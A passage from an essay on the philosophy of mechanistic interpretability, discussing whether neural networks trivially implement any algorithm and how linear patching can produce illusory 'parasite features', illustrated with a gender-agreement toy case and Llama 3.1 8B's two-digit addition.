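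Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar objection decades ago, arguing that simple theories of computation make it trivially easy for a physical object to implement a program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also cause each other's states in the right way. The new proof is stronger because it meets this causal requirement.

One reply is to allow only linear translations, which the proof doesn't cover. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. They also note that their result shows that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

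Geiger and colleagues build on that limit. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network may implement every algorithm, but deny that every such claim is explanatory. If a child has learnt the algorithm for shapes and faces, we can predict that the child will also manage with arrows that point up or down. A translation that itself performs the whole computation gives us little reason to expect a network to handle new cases in this way. This seems to me the best reply because, like Shea's distinction, it is tested by what happens when the subject matter changes.

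### Parasite features

Linear translations can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a layer has one unit that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections. A second unit makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative. "The man" produces (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" produces (1, −0.5), so both get a singular verb. If we patch from "the woman" into "the man" only along the diagonal between the two axes, we add 1 to both numbers. This gives (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The network appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but only because the patch combines two unrelated directions.

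The researchers found such "parasite features" in real models, including in a case where the proposed algorithm was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it might do so by representing whether to carry a 1. If so, patching "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotation alone found no state that did this, but a slightly more flexible linear translation did. But removing the two dimensions it found only reduced accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The translation had apparently joined a direction that separates sums with and without a carry to another that raises or lowers the answer by ten. The researchers could also use the first direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

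The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues identified create a similar illusion, except that one of the two directions has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation might lie partly along such a direction. That reply doesn't help with parasite features, because the model may use both directions, but not together.

The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the supposed carry, since other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one. A better test would remove the state and compare accuracy on sums that need a carry with accuracy on sums that don't, with digits that weren't used to find the state. If accuracy fell only on the sums with a carry, whatever their digits, we would have good reason to say that the state represents a carry.
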